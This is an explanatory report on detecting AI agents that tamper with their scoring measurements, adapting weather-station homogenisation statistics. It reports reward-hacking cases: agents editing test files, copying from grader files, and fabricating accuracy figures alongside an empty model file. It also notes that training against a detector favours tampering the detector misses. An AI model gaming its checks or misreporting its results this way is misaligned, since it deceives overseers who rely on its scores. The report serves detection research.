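# Detecting when an AI agent has tampered with the measurements it is scored on

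## What does it mean to tamper with a measurement, and why look at weather stations?

Measurement tampering means interfering with how people measure or record an outcome so that it looks better than it is. Winding back a car's odometer is an everyday example. Some AI systems, given a task and an automatic test to check the result, have edited the test. Anyone who trains or judges such a system by its scores needs a way to tell when it has changed the measurement instead of improving its work.

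Climatologists have had a related problem for much longer. When a weather service moves a thermometer from a town to an airport, or swaps one type of thermometer for another, the temperature record can jump even though the climate has not changed. Over several decades, they have developed statistical methods for finding such jumps and tried them on records from thousands of stations. It is an open question how much of that work applies to AI agents' scores.

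### Agents, rewards and scores

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. It reads files, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next step, repeating this until it submits a result. The software around the model, called the harness, runs it, gives it tools, and records and scores its work. The environment is everything the agent can observe or change. For a programming task, this is usually a folder of files and a command line.

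Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grading program turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. After many thousands of attempts, the agent has become good at getting a high reward, and it may also be very good at the task.

The number an AI agent is scored on is usually a proxy score, a stand-in for the outcome people want. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A developer who wants a function that always behaves as intended checks whether it passes some test cases, and a company that wants satisfied users measures how long they stay on its website. Evaluators who compare finished models depend on proxy scores just as much as trainers do. NIST, the US standards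 institute, points out that automatic grading has to capture what the evaluator meant and resist subversion, and that agents able to run code have many more ways to reach unintended solutions.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. DeepMind (2020) had already collected around 60 examples under the related name "specification gaming", and compared them to a student copying a classmate's homework. Measurement tampering is one kind of reward hacking, and a programming exercise shows how it differs from other kinds.

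### Passing the test and changing the test

Suppose an agent must write a function `add` that returns the sum of two numbers, and the grader runs two tests: `add(1, 1)` should give 2, and `add(2, 2)` should give 4. The agent submits a function that ignores its second argument and returns twice the first. The function is wrong, since `add(1, 2)` returns 2, but it passes both tests because their author happened to pick pairs of equal numbers. The tests ran as written, so this example, from Roger and colleagues, is reward hacking without any interference in the measurement.

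Suppose an agent writes a function that always returns 0, so both tests fail. The agent then changes the expected answers in the test file from 2 and 4 to 0 and reruns the tests, and the harness records two passes. This is measurement tampering because the agent altered the instrument used to score it.

We can tell the two cases apart by scoring the finished work again with an untouched copy of the original measurement and checking whether the score stays the same. The doubling function passes again, but the function that returns 0 fails. An agent that finds the answer key and copies from it also keeps its score, so it has cheated without tampering.

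Recent benchmarks make much the same distinction. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts reward hacking into six categories and reserves "tampering" for changes to the code or state that the evaluation relies on, such as editing a verifier or rewriting a scoring script. It has separate categories for tailoring a solution to the visible tests and for taking answers from files that were never part of the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) lists hardcoding the test cases and editing the test files as different hacks. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu, 2026), which covers agents that build machine-learning models, distinguishes changing how a metric is computed or reported from looking at the held-out data.

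Thaman recorded two episodes, one that is easy to classify as leakage or tampering and one that is not. In the easy case, OpenAI's model o3 had to pick out certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found an index file meant for the grader that already listed the identifiers, and copied them in two steps. This was leakage, and it left the measurement intact. In the other case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a classifier and evaluate it. It read the submission checker and inferred that the checker never loaded the trained model, so it invented plausible accuracy figures, wrote them into the report and saved an empty model file.

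Thaman classifies this second episode as "sequence manipulation" because the agent skipped required steps. Nobody altered the checker, and the fake submission would pass it again. But the evaluation step was a measurement, and the agent recorded a result without carrying it out, as a weather observer might fill in the logbook without reading the thermometer. It seems more sensible to count this as tampering. The untouched measurement in the check above therefore has to include every step that was supposed to produce the number, not only the last program that reads it.

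Less is known about how often agents tamper than about how often they cheat. Thaman's exploit rates for 13 models, which pool all six categories, range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher rates for nine current agents, from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, but its environments deliberately give agents an opportunity to cheat, and most of the acts it counts are reading hidden answers. Neither set of figures is a tampering rate. Frontier models do sometimes tamper, though. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, describes models raising their scores by modifying tests or scoring code. Reward gaming can also contribute to harm well beyond a wrong score. Phan and colleagues cite it as a factor in a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under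 evaluation breached another company.

### A line that its own proponents found blurred

In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, Greenblatt (2023) named reliance on "somewhat fuzzy properties" as the main weakness of the approach. The team, which did the most to establish the term "measurement tampering", had found no precise definition for deciding whether a given dataset has that structure.

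Roger and colleagues divide reward hacking into two parts in their paper's glossary. In specification gaming, the agent does something bad that earns a high reward under the rule the developers wrote. In reward tampering, that rule would give a low reward, but the training algorithm receives a high one anyway. Measurement tampering can fall under either heading, depending on how the rule is worded. If the rule is "one point when the tests report a pass", an agent that edits the tests to make them pass has satisfied the rule, so this is specification gaming. If the rule is "one point when the function is correct", the same edit is reward tampering, because it corrupts the evidence used to award the point.

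Their examples make the distinction even less clear. One of their four datasets uses the doubling function as a stand-in for tampering, although no test has changed. They do say that the datasets are toy versions.

Asking what the agent altered avoids most of this, because the answer does not depend on the wording of a rule. An agent has tampered if it altered the measuring or the recording, but not if it only altered the work, however bad the work is. This definition is broader than the one Roger and colleagues use, which requires that the AI purposefully subvert several measurements at once. Here one altered measurement is enough, and the agent's purpose doesn't matter, because purpose is hard to establish from records and the file has changed either way. Leaving purpose out also allows a comparison with thermometers, which have none.

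### What happens to a weather station

A long temperature record usually combines readings from many instruments, sites and observers. *Homogeneity Adjustments of In Situ Atmospheric Climate Data* (Peterson, Easterling and colleagues, 1998) calls a record homogeneous when only weather and climate cause its variations, and reports that most records spanning decades or more are not homogeneous. Records also change when stations move, or when weather services bring in new instruments, change the hours of observation or adopt a new formula for the daily mean. Finland changed the type of precipitation gauge across its whole network in 1909 and again in 1981. A document from 1904 describes a programme to put every thermometer in British East Africa into a grass-hut shelter.

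Most of these events leave a sudden step in the record. Others change it gradually, as when a town grows up around a station and warms it. A lasting change caused by how something is measured, rather than by the thing itself, is an artificial break, which climatologists call an inhomogeneity. In long temperature series, such breaks occur roughly every 15 to 20 years and are often about as large as the climate change of the whole twentieth century. They do not reliably cancel out across stations, because many stations tend to undergo the same kind of change in the same period. Early observers often put rain gauges on roofs, where wind carried some of the rain and snow past the opening, so precipitation totals from before about 1900 are some 10% too low.

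Homogenisation means finding artificial breaks and correcting for them, so that the remaining trend reflects the climate. It can change conclusions. In the Greater Alpine Region, it revealed a bias of about half a degree in the temperature trend between the 1870s and the 1980s.

### The shared model

The station record and the agent's score fit the same simple equation:

reported value = true value + artificial shift + noise

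or, for time *t*,

y(t) = m(t) + s(t) + e(t)

For a station, m(t) is the temperature that the original set-up would have recorded on average, s(t) is what moves and new instruments add to the reading, and e(t) is random scatter. In the simplest case, s(t) is zero until the station moves and constant afterwards. For an agent, t counts training steps or successive evaluations, m(t) is how well the agent really does the task, and s(t) is what tampering adds to the score.

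The central difficulty is that the record contains only y(t). Suppose a station averages 10.0 °C for thirty years and 10.8 °C for the next thirty. Perhaps the climate warmed by 0.8 °C, or the climate didn't change and the station's new site is 0.8 °C warmer, or the climate warmed by 1.5 °C and the new site reads 0.7 °C too low. All three would produce the same numbers. In general, adding any series to m(t) and subtracting it from s(t) leaves y(t) unchanged. More data will average away the noise, but it can't determine how much of the jump came from the climate and how much from the instrument.

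Peterson and colleagues point out that real climate change can hide an artificial break as well as imitate one. Similarly, if an agent's success rate on programming tasks rises from 40% to 70% during training, the agent may have learned either to program or to edit the tests. If the rate stays flat, the agent may be getting worse at programming and better at tampering.

For AI agents, s(t) also includes differences that tampering didn't cause. The doubling function makes the score differ from how well the agent really does the task, even though nobody altered the measurement. Statistics on scores can therefore show, at best, that the score no longer matches the outcome. Someone has to look at what the agent did to find out whether tampering is the reason.

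Climatologists use three tools on the problem:

- A changepoint test is a statistical test of whether, and when, the behaviour of a series changed.
- Comparison with neighbours means subtracting a reference series, a second record of the same or a closely related quantity, so that shared real changes largely cancel and an artificial break stands out.
- Metadata are records of events that could have changed a measurement, such as station histories for a thermometer, or file-access logs and code changes for an agent.

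A changepoint test on a single station's temperature record can locate a jump, but it cannot show whether the climate or a change at the station caused it. Finding the cause requires a neighbouring station's record for comparison or a history of changes at the station.

### Accident and incentive

Weather services moved thermometers for practical reasons, such as when the old site was needed for something else or when the arrival of aeroplanes created a need for forecasts at the airport. They weren't trying to hide the move, so the date and size of the resulting break don't depend on the test that a climatologist will run on the record decades later. A test that catches most one-degree breaks in one network can therefore be expected to do about as well in another network of the same kind.

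With a trained agent, this independence can fail. Suppose developers run a tampering detector on every attempt and give no reward to the attempts it flags. Tampering that the detector misses still gets the full reward, so the training algorithm makes it more likely next time, as it would any rewarded behaviour. This can happen even if the agent has no plan or wish to deceive. After enough training, the remaining tampering will tend to be the kind the detector is worst at finding, and the detector's power, meaning the probability that it detects a break that is there, will be lower than when the developers first measured it.

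Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this pressure, since their datasets are fixed and nothing in them was optimised to escape detection. Many current agents make little effort to hide. Thaman found that the model's written reasoning contained an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72% of reward hacking episodes, often presented as ordinary problem-solving. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch many of those cases today. If developers start withholding reward based on what the monitor catches, the 72% figure will no longer be a reliable estimate of how often agents reveal their exploits.

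## How does a statistical test find a break in one record?

A changepoint test splits a record in two at every possible date, finds the split where the averages of the two parts differ most clearly, and checks whether random scatter could have produced so large a difference. A shift in the average is one of the most widely studied kinds of change, and it most closely matches the effect of an agent that starts tampering at some point and keeps doing it. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026), an overview of the field, also lists tests for changes in trend, variance and correlation.

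### The standard normal homogeneity test

Climatologists often use the standard normal homogeneity test (SNHT), which Hans Alexandersson developed in the 1980s for precipitation records. The test also works on other series of numbers. Suppose developers save 40 checkpoints (copies of a model at successive stages of training) and score each on the same benchmark. The scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The first 20 average 44% and the last 20 average 56%.

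The first step is to standardise the scores by subtracting the overall average and dividing by the standard deviation. The first half now averages −0.6 and the second half +0.6. The next step is to calculate, for every checkpoint k from 1 to n − 1,

T(k) = k × (mean up to k)² + (n − k) × (mean after k)²

At checkpoint 20 this gives 20 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.36 = 14.4. At any other checkpoint, one side mixes low scores with high ones, which moves its mean towards zero and makes T smaller. If we ignore the scatter within each half, T is 8.6 at checkpoint 15 and 4.8 at checkpoint 10. The checkpoint with the largest T is the most likely date of the break.

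T(k) measures how much better two averages fit the standardised scores than one average does. A single average leaves a sum of squared errors of 40, while two averages, one for each half, leave 25.6. T(k) is the difference, 14.4.

The last step is to compare the largest T with a critical value, the level that pure noise would exceed only 5% of the time. For 40 values it is about 8.15, so 14.4 counts as a break. It also exceeds the 1% critical value of about 10.8. If the developers had picked checkpoint 20 in advance, because they knew something had changed then, a value of about 3.8 would have been enough. The critical value is higher for a search of all 39 possible dates because noise is more likely to produce a large T on at least one of them.

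Statisticians find the critical values by simulating many series of pure noise, recording the largest T in each, and finding the level that 5% of the series exceed. Khaliq and Ouarda (2007), in *On the critical values of the standard normal homogeneity test (SNHT)*, used 30 batches of a million series for each of 108 record lengths. Rienzner and Ieva, in *Critical values improvement for the Standard Normal Homogeneity Test*, extended the tables to a false alarm rate of 0.01%, at which the test reports a break in one in 10,000 series that have none. Strict levels matter when testing many scores at once, because at the 5% level a thousand unbroken series would produce about 50 false alarms.

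*Homogeneity Testing and Adjustment of Climatic Time Series in Finland* (Tuomenvirta, 2002) tests a real record of the same length, the annual precipitation at Turku airport from 1960 to 1999. The values are expressed as a ratio to precipitation at neighbouring stations. T peaked at 18.1 in 1979. The station history showed that the observing site had moved within the airport, and the gauge at the new site caught about 8% more precipitation. After Tuomenvirta raised the earlier values by 8%, the test no longer found a significant break.

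SNHT is least reliable near the ends of a record. If the first of our 40 checkpoints scored three standard deviations from the average, T(1) would be about 9.2, and the test would count that single value as a break. Tuomenvirta therefore ignored results from the first and last five years of a series. Toreti (2011) also found that the test performs worse for breaks near the beginning or end. This is a problem for AI developers, who would most like to know about tampering that began in the last few checkpoints.

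### Records with several breaks

Breaks in the same record can hide one another. Tuomenvirta gives the example of the Kuopio weather station, which moved in July 1924 to a hill about 100 metres above the town and moved back down in June 1951. Its daily maximum temperatures dropped after the first move and rose after the second. On the full record from 1907 to 1998, SNHT gave a T of 25.4 at the first move, against a critical value of 9.0. Tuomenvirta then tested the years from 1924 onwards separately and found the second break, with a T of 59.5. Correcting the data for the second break raised T for the first from 25.4 to 75.1. The first break had looked much weaker because the warm years after 1951 raised the average for the whole period after the first move. An agent's score could follow a similar path if the agent learned to edit test files and the developers later locked them.

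Binary segmentation cuts the record at the largest break, then tests each piece again. *Detection of Undocumented Changepoints Using Multiple Test Statistics and Composite Reference Series* (Menne and Williams, 2005) uses a version that adds a merging step. After each round of cuts, the algorithm retests every stretch that contains just one of the breaks found so far. If the test no longer detects the break, the algorithm removes it and merges the two pieces. The process stops when a full round makes no cuts or mergers.

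The alternative is to compare whole sets of breaks and choose the set with the lowest total cost:

cost = squared errors within the segments + β × number of breaks

The penalty β is necessary because extra breaks always improve the fit. Lindau and Venema point out in *Advances in homogenization methods of climate series* (2013), a special issue of the Hungarian weather service's journal Időjárás, that this happens even in random series without breaks. With a break between every two values, the errors fall to zero. In the example with 40 checkpoints, the break at checkpoint 20 reduces the squared errors by 14.4, so it is worth including if β is below 14.4. The penalty serves the same purpose as a critical value and involves the same compromise, since raising it excludes more false breaks but also misses more small ones. Menne and Williams had to use a very strict nominal significance level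 of 0.00001 because looser settings produced too many breaks.

Forty checkpoints allow about 550 billion different sets of breaks, but nobody has to check them all. The best way to divide the first s checkpoints consists of a final segment, which begins just after some checkpoint t, and the best way to divide the first t checkpoints. If F(s) is the lowest cost for the first s checkpoints, and C is the squared error within a segment, then

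F(s) = the minimum over t < s of [F(t) + C(t+1 to s) + β]

A computer can solve this for s = 1, then s = 2, and so on to the end of the record. PELT, the algorithm that Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, speeds this up by discarding some values of t. If F(t) + C(t+1 to s) is at least as large as F(s), PELT can discard t, because a last break at s will be at least as good as one at t whatever the later scores are. PELT still finds the exact minimum, and its running time is roughly proportional to the length of the record when breaks keep occurring as the record grows.

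Researchers disagree about how much an exact search improves on binary segmentation. Killick and colleagues found PELT substantially more accurate. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, call binary segmentation one of the poorer methods, prone to error when breaks are close together or go in opposite directions. Menne and Williams, however, found that splitting with the merging step compared favourably with an exact search. The merging step may explain part of the disagreement, although Lindau and Venema cite a comparison in which it made no difference. Searching a training run with a few hundred checkpoints takes very little computing time either way, so the exact method seems the safer choice there.

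### Watching a score as it comes in

These methods analyse a finished record. To stop a training run soon after tampering begins, developers need a test that they can update at every checkpoint. The classical one is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total:

S(t) = the larger of 0 and S(t−1) + x(t) − a

Here x(t) is how far the new score lies above its earlier average, in standard deviations of the noise, and a is a small allowance, often 0.5. While nothing has changed, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. After a lasting rise in the score, the total grows, and the developers get an alarm when it passes a threshold such as 5.

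In the running example, the scatter within each half is about 8 percentage points, so the 12-point jump is 1.5 times the noise. The total would grow by about 1 per checkpoint and set off the alarm after about six checkpoints. If nothing changed, a false alarm would occur about once every 940 checkpoints on average. A shift one quarter the size of the noise would take about 140 checkpoints to detect. A lower threshold would shorten these delays but cause more false alarms.

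In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) encountered this trade-off in real training runs. They trained two agents together, one of which had to tell the other which landmark to approach, and changed the reward rule after 20,000 episodes. They monitored the rewards with a different running test, which compares the latest values with slightly older ones. On the raw rewards, it caught the change in only one of three runs, and more than 18,000 episodes late. On averages of the last eight rewards, it caught the change within about 100 episodes, but by then it had raised about 300 false alarms. Their own method, which tests how strongly the smoothed reward fluctuates, took about 250 episodes and raised about 11 false alarms before the change.

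### How small a shift can a test detect?

Suppose the true average rises by δ halfway through a record of n independent values with noise σ. Each half contains n/2 values, so its mean has a variance of σ² ÷ (n/2), or 2σ²/n. The variance of the difference between the two means is twice that, 4σ²/n, and its standard deviation is 2σ/√n. Dividing the shift by this standard deviation gives

z = δ√n / (2σ)

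People often treat z = 3 as clear evidence of a break. Reaching it takes n = 36 (σ/δ)² values, where σ is the size of the noise and δ is the size of the shift, so halving the shift quadruples the number of values required. It takes 36 values if the shift is as large as the noise, and 576 if the shift is a quarter as large.

If an AI agent succeeds on about half the tasks in a 100-task benchmark, and the results are independent, its score has a noise of 5 percentage points. Detecting tampering that turns 5 more failures per 100 tasks into apparent successes would then take 36 evaluations, 18 before the tampering began and 18 after. Detecting tampering that adds 1.25 points would take 576. A benchmark of 1,600 tasks would reduce the noise to 1.25 points, so 36 evaluations would be enough to detect the smaller change, but the total number of task attempts would still be 57,600.

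These figures are somewhat optimistic. Random scatter makes the measured shift smaller than the true one about half the time, so many shifts with an expected z of 3 will fall short of it. Searching for an unknown date also raises the threshold. For 576 values, the 5% critical value of SNHT is about 10.4, which corresponds to a z of about 3.2. The rule also assumes that the break falls in the middle of the record. With k of the n values before the break, z becomes (δ/σ) × √(k(n − k)/n). For a shift the size of the noise in a record of 40 checkpoints, z is 3.2 if the shift occurs halfway through, but 1.9 if only four checkpoints have followed it.

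### False breaks from autocorrelation and trends

The critical values and the detectability rule both assume that the noise in each value is independent of the noise in the next. Real records are often autocorrelated, meaning that high values tend to follow high values and low values tend to follow low ones. As a result, a run of high values can be mistaken for a new level. Scores from a training run are likely to be autocorrelated because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the previous one, so a lucky or unlucky change can last for several checkpoints.

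Even modest autocorrelation raises the critical value. Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2024), in *An Improved Ensemble of Land Surface Air Temperatures Since 1880*, simulated 50,000 series for each combination of length and autocorrelation. With a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring values and more than 500 values, the critical value at the 10% level was over 1.7 times that for independent noise. If the same ratio applied to 40 checkpoints, the 5% critical value would rise from 8.15 to about 14, and the T of 14.4 in the example would only just pass. The detectability rule changes by a similar factor, because at a correlation of 0.3, about 67 values provide as much information about an average as 36 independent ones.

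Autocorrelation is hard to estimate because a break also makes neighbouring values resemble each other. Chan and colleagues therefore estimate it in many short windows, most of which contain no break, and take the median. Smoothing a score before testing it makes the problem worse. Two successive eight-episode averages share seven of their eight values, which probably explains many of the 300 false alarms in the experiment by Saberi Khomami and Vassileva.

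Trends cause even more trouble in training runs, where scores are supposed to rise. If 40 scores climb in a straight line, with no noise and no jump, the second half still has a higher average than the first, and SNHT gives a T of 30 at the midpoint, about twice the value for the jump in the example. This happens because the test compares only one level with two, and two levels fit a slope much better.

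Shi and colleagues fitted a model that allows only steps to the Central England temperature series, which begins in 1659. The model found seven breaks, and the last few are upward steps that follow the warming. Standard methods for choosing between models don't reliably distinguish a trend from steps. The team generated 500 artificial series with the same gentle trend and scatter as the record since 1772. They then compared a step model with a trend model using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. BIC chose the correct trend model in only 18% of the series.

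One remedy is to check each apparent step afterwards. In *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons* (2009), Menne and Williams fit five models to the data around each break that SNHT finds, including a steady trend, a plain step and a step within a trend. If the steady trend has the best BIC, they drop the break. They prefer this to tests that model steps and trends together, because those tests have much lower power. But Shi and colleagues' simulations with weak trends suggest that this check will also make mistakes.

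The breaks a test finds also depend on the shape the analyst assumes for the trend. On the full Central England record, Shi and colleagues found breaks in 1700, 1739 and 1988 when each segment could have its own slope, but only the 1988 break when all segments had to share a slope. When the segments had to join without a jump, the only break was in 1973. Training scores often rise quickly and then level off, so a straight line would fit them poorly, and a test could easily report the leftover bend as a step.

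### A real improvement is also a break

Even after the developers allow for autocorrelation and the usual learning curve, the break at checkpoint 20 could come from a new skill or from edited tests, and T would be 14.4 either way. A larger T would make them more confident that something changed, but it wouldn't help them tell which of the two caused the break.

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) applies a CUSUM-type test to records of the situations an agent faced, the actions it took and the rewards it received. It tests whether the long-run reward for the best action in a given situation has changed, while allowing the agent's own behaviour to vary. This method could detect that somebody else had altered the grader during training. It would probably miss an agent that learns to edit the test file afresh in each attempt,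 because editing the file would have earned the same reward from the beginning, and the method deliberately ignores changes in the agent's behaviour.

Shi and colleagues used evidence from outside the Central England record to interpret its breaks. They attribute the breaks in the record's first century to poor data, partly because observers then often kept their thermometers in unheated rooms. They think the 1988 break fits the faster warming in records from around the world, but they don't rule out an artificial cause. To check, they suggest subtracting the records of the 15 stations behind the series from one another, in all 105 possible pairs, and looking for breaks in the differences.

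## How does comparison with neighbours separate a false change from a real one?

Two weather stations 20 kilometres apart have much the same heatwaves, cold winters and long-term warming, but they seldom move or get new thermometers at the same time. Subtracting a reference series, such as a neighbour's record, from the suspect record removes most of the weather and leaves the changes that happened at only one of the stations. The result is called a difference series.

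If stations A and B share the same true value m(t), each record is m(t) plus that station's own artificial shift s(t) and scatter e(t). The difference is

D(t) = [s_A(t) − s_B(t)] + [e_A(t) − e_B(t)]

The true value has dropped out, so a lasting jump in D(t) must come from a change at A or a change at B.

This comparison settles what caused the rise in the earlier example, where a station averages 10.0 °C for thirty years and 10.8 °C for the next thirty. Suppose a neighbour whose set-up never changes averages 9.5 °C in the first period, so the difference (station minus neighbour) is 0.5 °C. If the climate warms by 0.8 °C, both stations warm and the difference stays at 0.5 °C. If the climate doesn't change and the first station moves to a site that is 0.8 °C warmer, the difference rises to 1.3 °C. If the climate warms by 1.5 °C and the first station moves to a site that is 0.7 °C cooler, the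 neighbour reaches 11.0 °C and the difference falls to −0.2 °C.

The initial gap of half a degree doesn't affect the test, which detects only changes in the difference between the readings. Even a thermometer that has always read a degree too high can serve as a reference. For the same reason, the comparison cannot reveal a constant fault present from the first reading. If an agent inflated its score by the same amount at every checkpoint, the test would have no change to detect.

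Subtracting the reference also removes any trend that the record shares with it. SNHT, the changepoint test described above, produced a large false break at the midpoint of a single record that rose in a straight line. If the reference rises at the same rate, the difference is flat. For rainfall, climatologists usually divide by the reference instead of subtracting it, because a gauge that misses 8% of the rain loses more millimetres in a wet year than in a dry one.

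### How subtraction changes the noise

Much of the scatter in a temperature record is weather that reaches the neighbouring station as well, so some of it cancels. If the scatter in each record has variance σ², and the correlation between the two is ρ, then

variance of the difference = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The variance of the difference series is below σ² only when ρ is greater than one half. At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.2σ². The number of values a test needs is proportional to the variance, so detecting a given shift takes a fifth as many values as in a single record. A shift a quarter the size of the noise takes 576 values to detect in a single record and about 115 in the difference series. At ρ = 0.3, it would take about 806.

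Subtracting a poorly correlated neighbour's record can still be useful, because it removes real changes that both records share, even if the difference is noisier than the original record. American temperature stations rarely have poorly correlated neighbours. Menne and Williams compared stations in the US Cooperative Observer Network with their 100 nearest neighbours and found a correlation of at least 0.5 in more than 99.5% of cases and at least 0.8 in 90%.

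When a station has no close neighbours, a model can supply the reference. *A breakpoint detection in the mean model with heterogeneous variance* (2018) analyses water vapour measurements from satellite-navigation receivers at Syowa in Antarctica and Onsala in Sweden. These belong to a global network whose receivers are usually too far apart to share the same climate, so the reference for each one is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather by a global atmospheric model.

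### Averaging the neighbours, and why it causes false alarms

A jump in A minus B could have happened at either station. According to the review *Relative Homogenization of Climatic Time Series* (2024), the more common solution is to average several neighbours into one reference series. A one-degree jump at one of five equally weighted neighbours moves the average by only 0.2 °C, so analysts attribute the breaks they find to the suspect station.

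But the average also contains the breaks of every neighbour in it, and some are large enough to show. *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times* (2015) compares temperatures at Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with the average of three nearby stations. One break in the difference between them falls in 1914. The station history of Aberdeen, one of the three neighbours, records a change in 1915, so the break may have come from Aberdeen rather than Tuscaloosa.

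In their 2005 simulations, Menne and Williams measured how often breaks in the neighbours cause false alarms. They generated 1,000 suspect records without any breaks and compared each with the average of five neighbours. SNHT raised about 110 false alarms when the neighbours had no breaks either, over 700 when each neighbour had one break, and over 1,000 when each had two.

Checking the reference for breaks first does not solve the problem, because the reference's own record is noisy and the check misses small breaks. The difference series is more sensitive, so it reveals those breaks, and the analyst wrongly attributes them to the suspect station. Menne and Williams reduced the false alarms from about 700 to 165 by requiring two out of three combinations of test and reference to agree, but in their most realistic simulations about a quarter of the reported breaks were still false. They suggested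 comparing stations in pairs instead.

In 2009, Menne and Williams tested pairwise comparison on the same kinds of simulated records, and it did much better than comparison with an averaged reference. When the suspect record had no breaks and its neighbours had two each, the pairwise method correctly found no break in 95% of cases, while the averaged reference never did. When every station could have up to six breaks, 7% of the breaks detected by the pairwise method were false, compared with 41% for the average. The pairwise method missed more real breaks than the average did with only five neighbours, but found at least as many with seven or more.

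The US Historical Climatology Network, a set of 1,221 long-running stations, made the same change. Its original version compared each station with an average of those around it. Williams and Menne, in *A Comparison of the Original United States Historical Climatology Network (USHCN)*, write that the second version compares individual stations with one another, using more than 8,000 records, because this attributes breaks more reliably.

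### Choosing and testing the pairs

The 2009 algorithm first finds each station's 100 nearest neighbours and ranks them by how closely their month-to-month temperature changes correlate with the station's. It compares changes because an artificial jump distorts only one of them but raises or lowers every temperature after it. The algorithm keeps the 40 best-correlated neighbours. If some months have fewer than seven neighbours with data, it replaces the weakest of the 40 with any lower-ranked stations that cover those months.

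The algorithm then subtracts each neighbour's series from the station's and runs SNHT on every difference series, splitting and merging segments to allow for several breaks. Each neighbour gives the algorithm another chance to detect the same break, but these chances are not independent, because every difference series that includes A also includes A's noise. Two such series have an expected correlation of 0.5.

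Next, the algorithm uses the BIC check described earlier to drop apparent breaks that look more like part of a slope. A slope in a difference series means that one station is drifting relative to the other, perhaps because a town is growing around it. This check removes some false steps, but also some real ones. In simulations, it misclassified about 45% of the difference series with a step of half a standard deviation as steady trends, and about 5% of those with a step of one standard deviation.

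### Finding the station that changed

Suppose a network has four stations, A to D, and the only change is that A moves to a site 0.8 °C warmer in 1960. The differences A − B, A − C and A − D all jump by 0.8 °C that year, while B − C, B − D and C − D stay level.

A break in one pair could come from either station, so the algorithm first counts it against both. For 1960, A has a count of three and B, C and D have one each. The algorithm attributes the breaks to A, which has the highest count, and subtracts them from the counts of A's neighbours, leaving B, C and D with zero. It repeats this until no station has a count above one on any date. Because it keeps a separate count for each date, a move at C in 1985 would not affect the result for 1960.

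This method can tolerate some errors in the tests. If SNHT misses the break in A − D, A still has a count of two, while B and C have one each. But if SNHT finds the break only in A − B, A and B tie at one, and the algorithm attributes the break to neither.

Stopping at a count of one also removes many chance alarms, since a false break in a single pair adds only one to each station's count. In simulations where no station had a break, the pairwise method wrongly reported one at about 0.5% of the suspect stations, compared with about 11% for the averaged reference. The stopping rule probably explains much of this result.

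The method needs at least three records. With only a receiver and a reanalysis, as at Syowa, a test can find a break in the difference between them but cannot show which one changed.

Attribution is harder in real records than in this example. Domonkos (2021), in *Combination of using pairwise comparisons and composite reference series*, points out that noise can hide a break in some pairs and shift its apparent date in others. Analysts long dealt with this by inspecting the results by eye, which takes too long for a large network. Hannart, Mestre and Naveau (2014), in *An automatized homogenization procedure via pairwise comparisons*, automated the work differently, by measuring how similar the shifts in different pairs are and grouping those that probably belong together. In their simulations, this did better than both visual inspection and Menne and Williams's algorithm.

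### Dating the break and estimating its size

Even when every pair contains the same break, the date SNHT gives for it often varies slightly from pair to pair. The estimates scatter more for small breaks than for large ones. Menne and Williams measured the scatter by simulating series with a step of known size in the middle, and their algorithm uses the results to decide which dates probably refer to the same event. If the station history records a change within the plausible range, the algorithm uses that date. Otherwise it uses the most common date among the pairs.

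To estimate the size of a break, the algorithm measures the jump against each neighbour that has no break of its own for at least 24 months before and after. It needs at least three estimates and takes their median. Suppose five neighbours give jumps of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 °C. The median is 0.8 and the lower quartile is 0.7, a distance of 0.1. The algorithm multiplies that distance by 2.5 and subtracts the result from the median, which gives 0.55. Because this is above zero, it accepts the break and adjusts the earlier part of the record by 0.8 °C to match the latest set-up. If the estimates varied so much that the final figure fell below zero, it would leave the record unchanged.

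At Chula Vista, California, the algorithm found two breaks in the maximum temperatures. Both matched recorded station moves, in January 1982 and April 1985.

The minimum temperatures at Cheesman in Colorado were harder to correct because they repeatedly drifted away from those of the surrounding stations, sometimes by more than 4 °C in five years, and then jumped. When the algorithm removed the jumps but kept the drifts, the adjusted record had an impossible trend. Menne and Williams judged that 15–20% of the adjusted records in the US Historical Climatology Network had similar problems, so they changed the algorithm to estimate every adjustment as a plain step. This offsets much of the drift and brings a station's trend closer to its neighbours'.

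### The assumptions behind the comparison

Comparison with neighbours assumes that they share the real signal. Stations in the same region share it only approximately, and less closely over short periods than over long ones. If a valley warms faster than the hills around it, the difference series will show a change that no instrument caused.

The comparison also assumes that faults at different stations are independent. When Finland changed the precipitation gauge across its whole network, comparing Finnish stations with each other would have shown little, because the change affected all of them. Menne and Williams acknowledge that their method doesn't work if every station changes on exactly the same date. It can handle a staggered change better, because some neighbours still have the old instrument when each station switches. US Cooperative stations made such a change in the mid and late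 1980s, when about two-thirds of them replaced glass thermometers with electronic ones.

Choosing neighbours by correlation can make dependence worse. If two stations have the same artificial jump, the jump raises the correlation between their records, so an analyst may give most weight to the stations that hide the fault. Correlating month-to-month changes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it when many stations change in the same month.

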